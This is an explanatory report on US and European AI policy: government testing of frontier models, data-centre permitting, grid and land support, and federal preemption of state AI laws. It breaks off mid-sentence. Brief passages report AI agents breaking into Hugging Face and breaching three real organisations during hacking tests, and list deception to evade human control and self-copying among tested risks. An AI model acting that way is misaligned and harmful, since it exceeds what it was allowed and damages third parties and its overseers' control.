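# How governments test advanced AI models and enforce safety rules while promoting AI infrastructure

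## What governments are trying to do

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States. The same model can answer a schoolchild's question, write software and search that software for security holes. It can also act as an "agent", carrying out long tasks on a computer with little human involvement. Governments have taken on the jobs of promoting these models and checking them.

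To promote AI, governments help companies get the land, permits, chips and large amounts of electricity they need for data centres, where models are trained and run. Governments also remove rules that they think slow the companies down. And they compete for influence abroad, particularly over technical standards, because a country whose methods become the international norm can more easily sell products that use those methods.

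Governments check advanced AI through evaluation and enforcement. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Enforcement means using legal power to make a developer comply, through demands for information, inspections, orders, fines and bans. A government can have one without the other. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests frontier models but has no power to block them. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under a binding law, the AI Act.

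### Why the same government does both

The same AI capability is often both useful and dangerous. A model that finds flaws in software can help a hospital's engineers repair them or help an intruder exploit them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), President Trump's June 2026 order on advanced AI treats the technology as both a strategic asset and an "attack vector", a way into somebody's systems.

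Governments also have a commercial reason to support testing, which may make buyers more willing to adopt AI. Hospitals and banks hesitate to buy a system whose behaviour nobody can vouch for. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, archived by AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House blamed slow adoption partly on distrust and a lack of clear standards for managing risk. It recommended evaluations to measure the reliability of AI in regulated industries.

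A government can test AI models for safety and promote its AI industry without conflict until a test result would delay a domestic company by a month or lose it a large customer. In the United States, one small office does both jobs. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory measurement agency in the Commerce Department. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the office's current duties, which include testing models for risks to national security, guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and helping to ensure US dominance of international standards. The Department of Commerce gave the centre much the same combination of testing and promotion duties under its earlier name.

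The centre's name has changed with the politics. It was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped "safety" from the title and it became CAISI. *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* (MeriTalk) reports that he complained that officials had long used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and in the same announcement promised that CAISI would keep commercial systems secure. The latest name, CAISSI, reflects a September 2026 order. *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* (ExecutiveGov) reports that the order told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Most documents defining the centre's work still use the older name, CAISI.

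### The five links

Cars make a useful comparison, and the Associated Press drew it in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, a report of November 2026. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration puts dummies in cars, runs the cars into walls, publishes the data and prescribes national safety standards. Nobody has to ask what a car is, or beg the manufacturer for one. With AI models every one of those steps is open to dispute, so it helps to separate them. Checking a frontier model is a chain of five links:

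1. **Someone decides which models count.** The line may depend on the amount of computation that went into training, or on a measured ability such as hacking. A model on the wrong side of the line escapes everything that follows.
2. **Someone gets access.** Testers may get the same product as any customer, or a version with its safeguards switched off, or information about how the developer trained it. These are very different things to test.
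3. **Someone runs a test.** It might measure whether the model can break into a protected network, or how much practical help it would give a person who wanted to make a pathogen.
4. **A result leads to a decision.** The model goes out as planned, or goes out later, or goes to selected customers only, or the developer repairs it first.
5. **A power stands behind the decision.** If the developer disagrees, either somebody can compel it or nobody can.

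MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, a US bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026. The Commerce Department would write the regulations for "covered foundation models", presumably including which models count as covered. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals-intelligence agency, access to those models before release, along with information about their training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or assist with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would then make recommendations, which the developer would generally have to carry out before releasing the model.

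The bill has only gone to committee, but it is a useful example because it is complete, while most schemes now in operation lack one or two parts. CAISI, for instance, gets access to models and tests them, but it cannot order anyone to act on the results.

### Who runs the test, and who may refuse it

Developers test their models first because they have them before anyone else. They also know the models best, but they have the most to lose from a bad result. Their tests still have value, since developers do not always judge their own models leniently. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos from public release because it judged the model too dangerous. But outsiders have to take a company's word for what it tested and how hard it tried.

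SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised private audits under a voluntary accord with the White House. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, a Reuters report of 3 December 2026, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of December to monitor model safety. They will also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January 2027.

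Government officials who test a model can draw on secrets that private auditors may not see, such as classified knowledge of weapons or foreign hacking. Gottheimer argues against relying on private testers because they lack both the capacity and the security clearances. His point about clearances is the stronger one, since CAISI, the civilian government tester, also has limited capacity. The Associated Press put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and found that it had no permanent director. Government tests are not fully independent either. Two former officials told the news agency that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

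A developer can decline or leave a voluntary testing scheme without breaking the law, but refusing to take part in a mandatory one carries a legal consequence. Either kind of scheme can use government or private outside testers. For example, a legislature could require companies to pay for private audits, while CAISI's government tests rely on agreements that developers choose to sign.

The strictest mandatory form is licensing, under which nobody may develop or release a model until the government approves it. The White House's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a voluntary review and expressly stated that it did not authorise any licensing requirement. The President said he refused to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". Gottheimer argues that voluntary testing cannot substitute for national security oversight.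 A cooperative developer hands over its model under either system, so compulsion matters only for a developer that would rather not, or that disputes the result. However, the Gottheimer bill would let a developer release its model if the government failed to finish the review in time, so if the reviewer were understaffed, the mandatory check would only delay release.

### America's AI Action Plan

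*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, is the clearest example of a single document that covers both AI promotion and evaluation. Its three pillars are accelerating innovation, building infrastructure, and leading in international diplomacy and security.

Most of the plan aims to promote AI. Under the first pillar, federal agencies are to ask businesses which regulations hinder AI, then revise or repeal them. They are also to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funding, and to review past investigations by the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency, for legal theories that unduly burden AI innovation. The second pillar covers faster environmental permits for data centres, federal land for them and their power plants, a stronger electricity grid and domestic chip factories. The third covers exporting complete packages of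 American hardware, models, software and standards to allies, tightening export controls on chips, and resisting Chinese influence in international bodies.

CAISI has work under all three pillars, and the range is wide for so small an office. In the full text at AGORA, its tasks fall out roughly like this:

| Pillar | What CAISI is to do, alone or with other agencies |
|---|---|
| Innovation | Evaluate Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points; help federal agencies run their own evaluations and hold meetings on evaluation methods at least twice a year; support research on why models behave as they do and how to control them; help American developers protect their work from hackers and insiders |
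| Infrastructure | Help to write security standards for the most sensitive data centres; help to set up a centre for sharing information about AI security threats; help to prepare for incidents in which AI systems fail |
| Diplomacy and security | Evaluate frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with their developers; look for backdoors and other hidden behaviour in adversaries' systems; compare American and foreign capabilities; recruit leading researchers |

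The last row describes the main testing task. The White House named cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons as the risks to look for. It singled out American models because the United States leads in AI, so the dangers in its models are likely to show what foreign adversaries will have before long. By this reasoning, testing an American model is partly a way to gather intelligence about future foreign threats. That helps explain why the section is under diplomacy and security rather than product regulation.

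The plan includes two of the five links, testing and access through partnership. It sets no threshold for which models are covered and no step that follows from a bad result. The closest it comes is a suggestion that regulators should "over time" explore using evaluations when they apply existing law. These omissions look deliberate, because the White House wrote in the passage on freely downloadable models that whether and how to release a model is fundamentally up to the developer. Yet the administration supported compulsion elsewhere in the plan. A malicious buyer could use synthetic DNA to build a pathogen, and for the screening of DNA orders the White House wanted a binding requirement for every institution that takes federal research money, with enforcement mechanisms "rather than relying on voluntary attestation".

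### What changed in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview turned the cyber risk that the plan had forecast into a present problem. A legal commentary on Mondaq says that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber can find and exploit serious software vulnerabilities on their own and at scale, and that they prompted the change in White House policy. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) likewise traces an earlier draft order, which Trump had backed away from, partly to Mythos. The order he signed on 2 June names no model, so the causal claim rests on outside observers and on the timing, which fits well.

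Observers who called the June order a sharp turn slightly overstated the change. The administration had revoked its predecessor's AI order on its first day, but it kept the testing office open and in July 2025 asked it to test for these same dangers. Axios's *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* had already described a pivot in May, when CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The White House fact sheet for the June order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lists the removal of Biden-era AI policies among the President's achievements, as though the new review continued the same programme. The urgency did change, and so did who was in charge, since the order gives the NSA's director the decision on which models count.

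In July, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, during a test of their hacking ability. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

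These incidents came too late to explain the June order, but they are part of the background to the Gottheimer bill, which its sponsor announced in September, and the White House accord of the same month. The accord's signatories have agreed to set up controls, including some to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". The incidents also showed that a review shortly before release can come too late. Such a review is a sensible response to the concern raised by Mythos, which was what strangers might do with a model after its release. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face did their damage during a developer's own test, with no outside user involved.

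## How governments speed up data centres and power supply

The largest new data centres need as much electricity as a city. A single campus planned for Paducah, Kentucky, would draw 1.8 gigawatts. Running at full power all year, it would use nearly 16 terawatt-hours (TWh), about 3% of the roughly 485 TWh that data centres used worldwide in 2025.

Data centre builders have plenty of money. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026. But builders cannot simply buy permission to build, or a grid connection that arrives before their chips are out of date. Governments grant the permission and regulate the grid, so most of the useful help they can give is with permits and grid connections.

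### Permits

A US data centre needs local planning and building permits, and usually a state air-quality permit for its generators. Federal agencies get involved when a project uses federal land, fills a wetland, threatens a protected species or takes federal money. The agency may then have to study the environmental effects under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), a 1970 law, before approving the project. *House Passes Bill Speeding Permitting Review for Energy and Infrastructure* (2025), an Associated Press report carried by Broadband Breakfast, cites a study that found these reviews often total nearly 600 pages and take nearly five years.

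President Trump's order of July 2025, printed in the Federal Register as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), is meant to shorten that wait. A data-centre project qualifies if it adds more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand, has a sponsor that commits at least $500 million, or protects national security. The secretaries of defence, the interior, commerce and energy can also designate other projects at their discretion, so a project can qualify without meeting any of these criteria. Power lines, gas pipelines, chip factories and equipment for gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal power can qualify too, but the order does not name wind or solar.

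Trump told agencies to handle as much of the permitting for these projects as possible in bulk. They were to create more "categorical exclusions", which let a project skip the full study if it belongs to a class of actions the agency has already judged normally harmless. Wildlife officials were to hold one consultation covering common construction work over the next ten years, instead of a new one for each site. The Army, which issues permits for building in wetlands and rivers, was to consider a standing nationwide permit. The federal permitting council could also post a project and its timetable on a public dashboard, which lets the public see when an agency is late but does not force it to be on time.

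A president can tell agencies how to apply permitting law, but only Congress can change it, as it did in the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which Trump signed on 3 December 2026. CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects* calls it the biggest overhaul of the permitting process in decades. *BAAJA Permitting Reform* (2026), by the law firm Sheppard, describes one- or two-year deadlines for NEPA reviews and a cut in ordinary endangered species consultations from 90 days to 60. Agencies then have 120 days in most cases to decide after finishing a review, according to Contractor's *House Passes Bipartisan Permitting Reform Bill*.

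The changes to lawsuits may matter more than the deadlines. Opponents of a project now generally have 150 days to bring a NEPA case, down from six years. If they win, the court ordinarily sends the study back to the agency for correction while the approval stands and building continues, which removes most of a neighbour's reason to sue. Lenders no longer have to worry that a project will lose its permit in year four over a defect in the paperwork. Sheppard notes that courts can still grant temporary relief for qualifying breaches of other laws.

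The federal changes don't alter a town's planning rules. A data centre on private land, with no wetland and no federal money, may not have needed a NEPA review even before the changes. They matter to its builder mainly because the power line or gas pipeline serving the site often did need one.

### Public land

Federal sites can be easier to build data centres on than private land because they offer plenty of space and a single owner that supports the project. On private land, a developer has to assemble the plot and persuade local elected officials. The Energy Department, which holds large tracts left over from nuclear weapons work, has gone furthest in offering its land for data centres.

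MeriTalk's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center Project* describes how the US Department of Energy chose a developer for a data centre at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. The department named 16 federal sites as possible data centre locations in April 2025, asked for proposals for Savannah River that September, and picked Amentum, an engineering contractor, in July 2026. The plan is for a one-gigawatt data centre with about two gigawatts of its own generation, using gas at first and nuclear later. The selection gave Amentum the right to negotiate a lease. A final award still depended on those negotiations, permits, and safety and security reviews.

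The Paducah campus is on the grounds of a uranium enrichment plant that closed in 2013 and that the department expects to finish cleaning up in 2065. WTOP News' *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant into an AI data* (2026) puts the cost of the campus at $100 billion. Brookfield, an investment firm, would develop and run the data centre, and the power company NextEra Energy would build two gigawatts of gas generation and a large bank of batteries. State regulators must approve the power agreement, and the partners expect to finish construction in 2031. Federal land can provide a site, but it does little to shorten the years it takes to build a power station.

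Local people get some jobs from the project. In *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026), the Department of Energy promises about 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent ones. That is about one permanent job for every $167 million invested, which helps explain why a town might support the project less strongly than the department does.

Britain offers a similar package through its AI Growth Zones, which the government announced in January 2025 with Culham in Oxfordshire as the first site. Local authorities or developers propose sites, and the government offers those it selects faster planning decisions and help with a grid connection. Unlike with the American sites, the state need not own the land. Handling planning and power together makes sense because a data centre needs both a permit and electricity to operate.

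### Grid connection

To connect a data centre to the grid, the builder applies to the local utility or the regional grid operator. Engineers study whether the existing lines and power stations can handle the new load and, if not, what needs to be built. New power stations need a similar study, so those meant to supply the data centre may have to wait too.

Connecting power projects and data centres to the grid can take years, though the best figures here are second-hand. Freedom Bunker's *In Major Win For Nuclear Energy, Nearly Half Of Senate Democrats Join* (2026), a repost of market commentary, credits Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory with finding that the median power project built in the previous year had waited more than five years from requesting a connection to starting operation. It also quotes a venture capitalist who says that fully connecting a large data centre can take five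 to ten years. Even the reactor due to restart at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which supplied the regional grid until 2019, might not be able to deliver its full output again until 2031, according to the grid operator.

BAAJA addresses the shortage of transmission lines by giving the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate power transmission, more authority to approve lines between states when state permitting stalls. It also exempts certain upgrades along existing routes from NEPA review. Approved lines still need funding, transformers and crews before they can be built.

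Data centres can get power faster by building their own power station, which engineers call generation "behind the meter". The Paducah and Savannah River plans both include this. Under BAAJA, states may require a data centre to procure new generation or accept limits on what it draws from the grid as a condition of connection. Such limits can benefit both sides, because utilities build for the few hours of highest demand and a customer that can cut back in those hours needs less new equipment. They are less attractive to a company that wants to keep expensive chips busy all day.

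### Public money and tax relief

In July 2025, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to launch a financial support initiative, but the order sets no budget. The support could include loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and "offtake agreements", which are promises to buy a project's output that make it easier for the builder to borrow. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) lists chip and networking facilities among the projects that could benefit.

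Federal funding can itself trigger a review under the National Environmental Policy Act, on the theory that a government paying for a project shares responsibility for it. Trump told agencies to presume that they lack substantial control over a project if they cover less than half its cost. The government could in principle put $49 billion into a $100 billion data centre campus without its money triggering a review.

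There is little sign that the big American projects need grants. At Paducah, the Department of Energy is mainly contributing the site, and private investors are to supply the $100 billion. Tax relief may be worth more to them than a grant. A Brookfield spokesperson estimated that 70% of the money would go on servers, chips and other equipment, and many US states waive sales tax on such purchases. At a rate of 6%, waiving the tax on $70 billion would save $4.2 billion, and the owner would save again when replacing the chips. These tax breaks mostly influence which state gets the data centre and do not speed up permits.

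European governments have fewer giant technology companies at home to fund data centres, so their plans rely more on public money. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", data centres with around 100,000 advanced AI chips each. Companies and governments would bid together, and the fund is supposed to attract private capital by carrying some of the risk. The whole fund, which would cover several sites, is roughly a quarter of the Paducah budget and about 3% of what the four American companies planned to spend in one year.

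### The testing conditions on federal sites

A government that provides land, permits and money can ask for something in return. In January 2025, six days before he left office, President Biden tried to use federal land to get access to frontier models. He did so in Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). A White House fact sheet (archived by the American Presidency Project) lists AI safety among the order's aims, alongside clean power and low prices.

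The Defence and Energy departments were each to look for at least three sites by the end of February 2025 and announce the winning developers by 30 June. Construction was to begin by January 2026, with full operation by the end of 2027. The developers would pay all the costs, including a market rent, and would have to procure enough new clean power to match the data centre's use hour by hour. (The gas plant planned for Paducah would not have counted unless it captured at least 90% of its carbon dioxide.)

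Biden told the departments to write several further terms into the leases, and these are the ones that bear on evaluation and security:

- **Evaluation agreement.** The owner or operator of a frontier data centre had to sign a memorandum of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute, the office that became CAISI. Its purpose was to facilitate joint research and evaluations, so that the institute could assess national-security "or other significant risks". It reached every model that anyone developed, acquired, modified, ran or stored at the site.
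- **Recurring assessments.** The companies had to take steps that included working with the government on regular assessments of what models developed on federal sites meant for national security. They also had to commit to giving the government access to those models for security purposes, on terms no worse than market rates.
- **Security standards.** The companies had to follow technical standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security. These covered the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. The institute would help to choose the standards and would write new guidelines for frontier training.
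- **Hardware rules.** Within a year the Defence Department was to issue regulations on protecting the computing hardware at its sites, with penalties. The Energy Department was to impose substantially the same requirements on its own.
- **Investors.** The companies had to report who was financing the data centre and the models, and to limit the involvement of anyone the departments considered a security risk.

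Applicants also had to submit plans for training and laboratory security. The departments were to weigh safety and security measures when choosing the winners.

The evaluation agreement applied by location, so nobody had to decide whether a model was dangerous enough to be covered. It also included models still in development. Testers with that kind of access might have had a chance to catch the problem behind the Hugging Face attack of July 2026.

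But the order did not specify what should happen after a bad test result. It set no pass mark or testing schedule and gave the institute no power to stop a training run. The lease could require a company to sign the memorandum, but how much access the institute got would depend on the memorandum's terms. The departments also had discretion over the lease terms, since Biden's instruction applied "as appropriate" and as far as they judged it consistent with national defence or the public interest.

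Even with determined officials, two gaps would have remained. A developer could avoid every condition by building on private land, and the company that signs the lease may not be the one that makes the models. At Paducah, the chosen operator is an investment firm that was still discussing the space with possible tenants when the department announced the deal. A memorandum with a landlord gives the government access only if the landlord passes the obligation on to its tenants.

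Trump revoked Biden's order on 23 July 2025 in his own order on permitting. He kept the use of federal land but dropped the evaluation agreement, the recurring assessments and the standards for model weights. The new order has no conditions about testing models. The closest provision makes leases on military bases subject to "security and force protection considerations", which concern the safety of the base.

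The department asked for proposals at Savannah River two months after the revocation, and in 2026 it chose partners for that site, Paducah, and Portsmouth, Ohio. The conditions were therefore gone before any of the three projects had a developer, so nobody found out whether a developer would have accepted them. CAISI continued to test models under voluntary agreements, but it lost the chance to negotiate with a company that wanted something only the government could give.

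Trump could have dropped the hourly clean-power rule and kept the evaluation agreement. The argument for dropping both is that each term gives builders another reason to go elsewhere, and a site that no one builds on produces neither computing power nor evaluations. This is a decent argument against the clean-power rule, which could have held up construction for years. It is much weaker against the evaluation agreement, which takes some of a developer's staff time but doesn't delay construction.

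### What builders and residents argue

Government help for data centre builders has met a strong reaction from the people affected. In the November 2026 elections, voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The firm also cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. The poll asked about both together, so the result doesn't separate voters worried about rogue software from those worried about electricity bills. The ballot measures are better evidence of how voters see data centres because they covered only data centres.

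Texas has paused grid approvals, which can hold up a project just as a refused building permit can. E&E News' *Data center energy bill hits speed bump* reports that Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House energy committee, called in June for a nationwide moratorium on new data centres. Democrats were then in the minority, and the call looked symbolic. They have since won both chambers, and Pallone is in line to chair the committee in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists data centres among the subjects on which the new majority has promised oversight.

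Residents most often complain about cost. A utility that builds a power line for a data centre may charge all its customers for it, and if the data centre closes early, households are left paying for the line. Others object to the noise and exhaust of gas turbines, the water used for cooling, or having no say. In Kentucky, a new group called Protect McCracken County has begun asking questions about local projects.

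Builders answer that the country needs the computing power and that delay is expensive. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said that more than a trillion dollars of projects with funding lined up were waiting on permits. On costs, technology companies have argued that regulators should treat them like any other large power user, according to E&E News' *House committee narrows data center energy bill*. That argument is partly fair, because a megawatt costs the grid the same whoever uses it. But Google and Microsoft also backed the Ratepayer Protection Act, a bill to keep data centres' energy costs off other people's bills, which suggests that they would rather pay for the grid than lose permission to build.

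BAAJA addressed both builders' demands for speed and residents' demands about bills. The Senate voted 73 to 25 to take it up on 9 November, six days after the election, and passed it later that month by 62 to 33. The House followed on 1 December by 249 to 176. FERC must now revise its pricing so that data centres pay towards the existing grid as well as the new equipment they need. Data centres must also provide financial assurances or contributions before a utility builds for them, and keep paying if they leave early. The September text applied the cost rules only to sites drawing 20 megawatts or more. Freedom Bunker reports that a rewrite on the weekend after the election extended them to data centres of every size. That change was probably a response to voters.

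The new policy should help households without stopping anyone from building data centres. Utah Public Radio's *Trump signs “BAAJA” bill featuring sweeping federal reforms for energy, infrastructure, development* (2026) reports an estimate by the consultancy Grid Strategies that data centres will contribute about $55 billion to transmission over a decade, some $35 billion more than under the old policy. The station took the figure from a statement by Senator Martin Heinrich, who co-wrote the bill, so it is a number the bill's sponsors chose to publicise. Even if the estimate is right, it averages $5.5 billion a year, less than 1% of what four companies planned to spend in 2026.

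The law does less to address the other complaints. It does not cover data centres' air pollution or water use, as Hindustan Times' *US Senate passes bill to speed up, energy infrastructure projects* points out. It may even worsen the air for people living nearby, because high grid charges give companies more reason to build gas plants on site. Mother Jones' *Congress passes massive and controversial energy permitting bill* (2026) describes on-site power for data centres as fast-growing and often highly polluting. Senator Ed Markey, who voted against the bill, said in a statement before the Senate vote that it limits people's ability to be heard when agencies approve projects such as very large data centres.

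The law does not favour clean energy or fossil fuels, which helps explain why both industries supported it, along with labour unions. Hannah Safford of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, told KIOS in *House sends sweeping permitting bill that's split environmentalists to Trump's desk* (2026) that each side is betting its own projects will win if building gets easier. Environmental groups that opposed the law think fossil-fuel projects will win for at least the next two years, while Trump's officials issue the permits. The law also makes those permits hard for a later administration to revoke.

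The next Congress may put more conditions on public help for data centres. Senator Mark Warner's Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act, introduced in July 2026, would require data centres to disclose their emissions, energy use and water use, and would give tax benefits only to those that meet efficiency standards. Biden's leases also made public help conditional, but on model testing rather than electricity and water use.

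## Removing and delaying AI rules

Governments can also help AI companies by removing rules or postponing those that have not taken effect. The Trump administration has revoked federal rules and is trying to override state ones, while the European Union and Britain have preferred delay. Most AI law deals with things like hiring software, faked nude pictures and chatbots that pass for people, not with testing frontier models, so the effect on safety depends on which rules are removed or delayed.

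### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Much of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), concerns civil rights, jobs, privacy and the government's own use of AI. Section 4.2, the part relevant to frontier models, directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". These were large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, or evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

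Biden used computing power as a stand-in for a model's abilities, which are hard to know before it is trained. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own criteria, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power if its theoretical maximum speed was at least 10^20 operations per second, fast enough for a training run to reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days.

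A developer had to tell the government what training it was doing or planning, who held the model weights, and how it protected them from theft. It also had to report the results of "red-team" tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. NIST was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had already run for certain dangers, including biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and a model's ability to copy itself.

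Compulsory reporting is much weaker than compulsory evaluation. Section 4.2 gave the government a right to see the developer's test results, but not to test the model itself. Before NIST's guidance existed, a company that had run no tests had no results to report. The section also set no consequence for a bad result, so a developer could report alarming findings and release the model the next day.

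Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, which the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, describes as a Cold War-era law giving the president powers to ensure the nation's defence. The law was an awkward basis for demanding safety tests from chatbot makers, but Congress had not passed anything better. The larger weakness was that a later president could revoke the order, as Trump did on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. A note in the U.S. Code, *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, places the revocation in paragraph (ggg) of a list of rescissions.

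The reporting duty ended that day, and the government lost its right to see developers' test results, so the revocation did remove a safety rule. The testing office survived, and so did the threshold of 10^26 operations, which California's frontier law and several later bills also use. The Congressional Research Service notes that some tasks in Trump's June 2026 order resemble those in Biden's. However, developers now share their models with the government only if they choose to. Trump's campaign against state laws has much more mixed targets.

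### Overriding the states

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, a principle called preemption. In 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large budget bill. It would have suspended many kinds of state rules, including safety rules for frontier models, without replacing them with a federal rule. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Republicans looked for another way to pass similar language that November, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, but that attempt also failed.

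Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on 11 December 2025. In it, he argued that some state laws, such as Colorado's law against "algorithmic discrimination", might force models to produce false results, and that some states were regulating business beyond their borders. He also objected to companies having to follow a "patchwork" of differing rules.

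The order pressures states in two main ways. First, an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department is charged with challenging state laws in court. To help it, the Commerce Department was to publish a list of "onerous" state laws by 11 March 2026, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Second, states with onerous laws lose access to funds from the federal broadband programme, BEAD, for purposes other than building networks, though this only works on a state that values the money more than the law.

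An executive order cannot override state law by itself. The federal government took over the regulation of airline prices and routes from the states through an act of Congress, as Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* points out. The task force has to persuade judges, one state law at a time, that the Constitution or an existing federal rule forbids it. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, told MS NOW for *Justice Department launches “task force” to attack state regulation of AI* that the President has "no free-standing authority" to challenge state AI laws or punish states for passing them.

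Weiser was soon defending his own state's law, which required developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems to guard against discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs, education and health care. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April 2026 to block the law before it took effect on 30 June, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. xAI argued that Colorado was violating free speech by making it alter its model, Grok, to suit the state's idea of fairness, and was also regulating business outside Colorado. The Justice Department argued that the law broke the guarantee of equal protection because it exempted efforts to increase diversity, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026).

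If that argument is right, a single national law with the same wording would be just as unconstitutional, so the argument is not about a patchwork of state laws. The case stopped before the judge decided the question. Both sides had asked for a pause because Colorado's legislators might change the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*. The legislators later rewrote it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

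In August the department also backed xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI tools that add realistic intimate body parts to pictures of people (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). The penalty is $500,000 for each violation. On 4 September the judge refused to suspend the ban, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue. The judge did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win the case, according to AI Challenge Watch's page on it, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The company has appealed. After a year of Executive Order 14365, neither case has settled how far a state may regulate AI.

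Neither law concerned the dangerous capabilities of frontier models. The clearest federal move against a state safety rule came in February 2026, when the White House wrote to the majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, and Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) credits the letter with helping to stop it. The bill's sponsor, Doug Fiefia, a Republican like the President, unseated a senator in the June primary with 69.5% of the vote and plans to bring the bill back.

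### The White House asks Congress

On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes it as a set of recommendations, so it changed no one's legal duties. By asking Congress to act, the White House conceded Weiser's point that only Congress can override state AI laws.

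Each proposal in Congress to override state AI laws has been gentler on the states than the last. In June 2026, two House members from different parties released a draft that would have stopped states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, directly affecting state safety laws. In return, large developers would have had to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The 2025 moratorium had offered no federal safety rule in exchange. A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states still opposed the freeze. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would also override state rules on frontier safety, though one of its sponsors now wants to let stronger state laws stand.

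### What differing state laws cost

The main argument for overriding the states is cost. A company selling the same AI product nationwide may have to meet dozens of different laws, and supporters of preemption say this slows down the whole economy. The best-known figure comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), by its chief economist Trevor Wagener, puts the gain to the federal budget at about $600 billion from 2026 to 2035. He reaches it by adding two sums:

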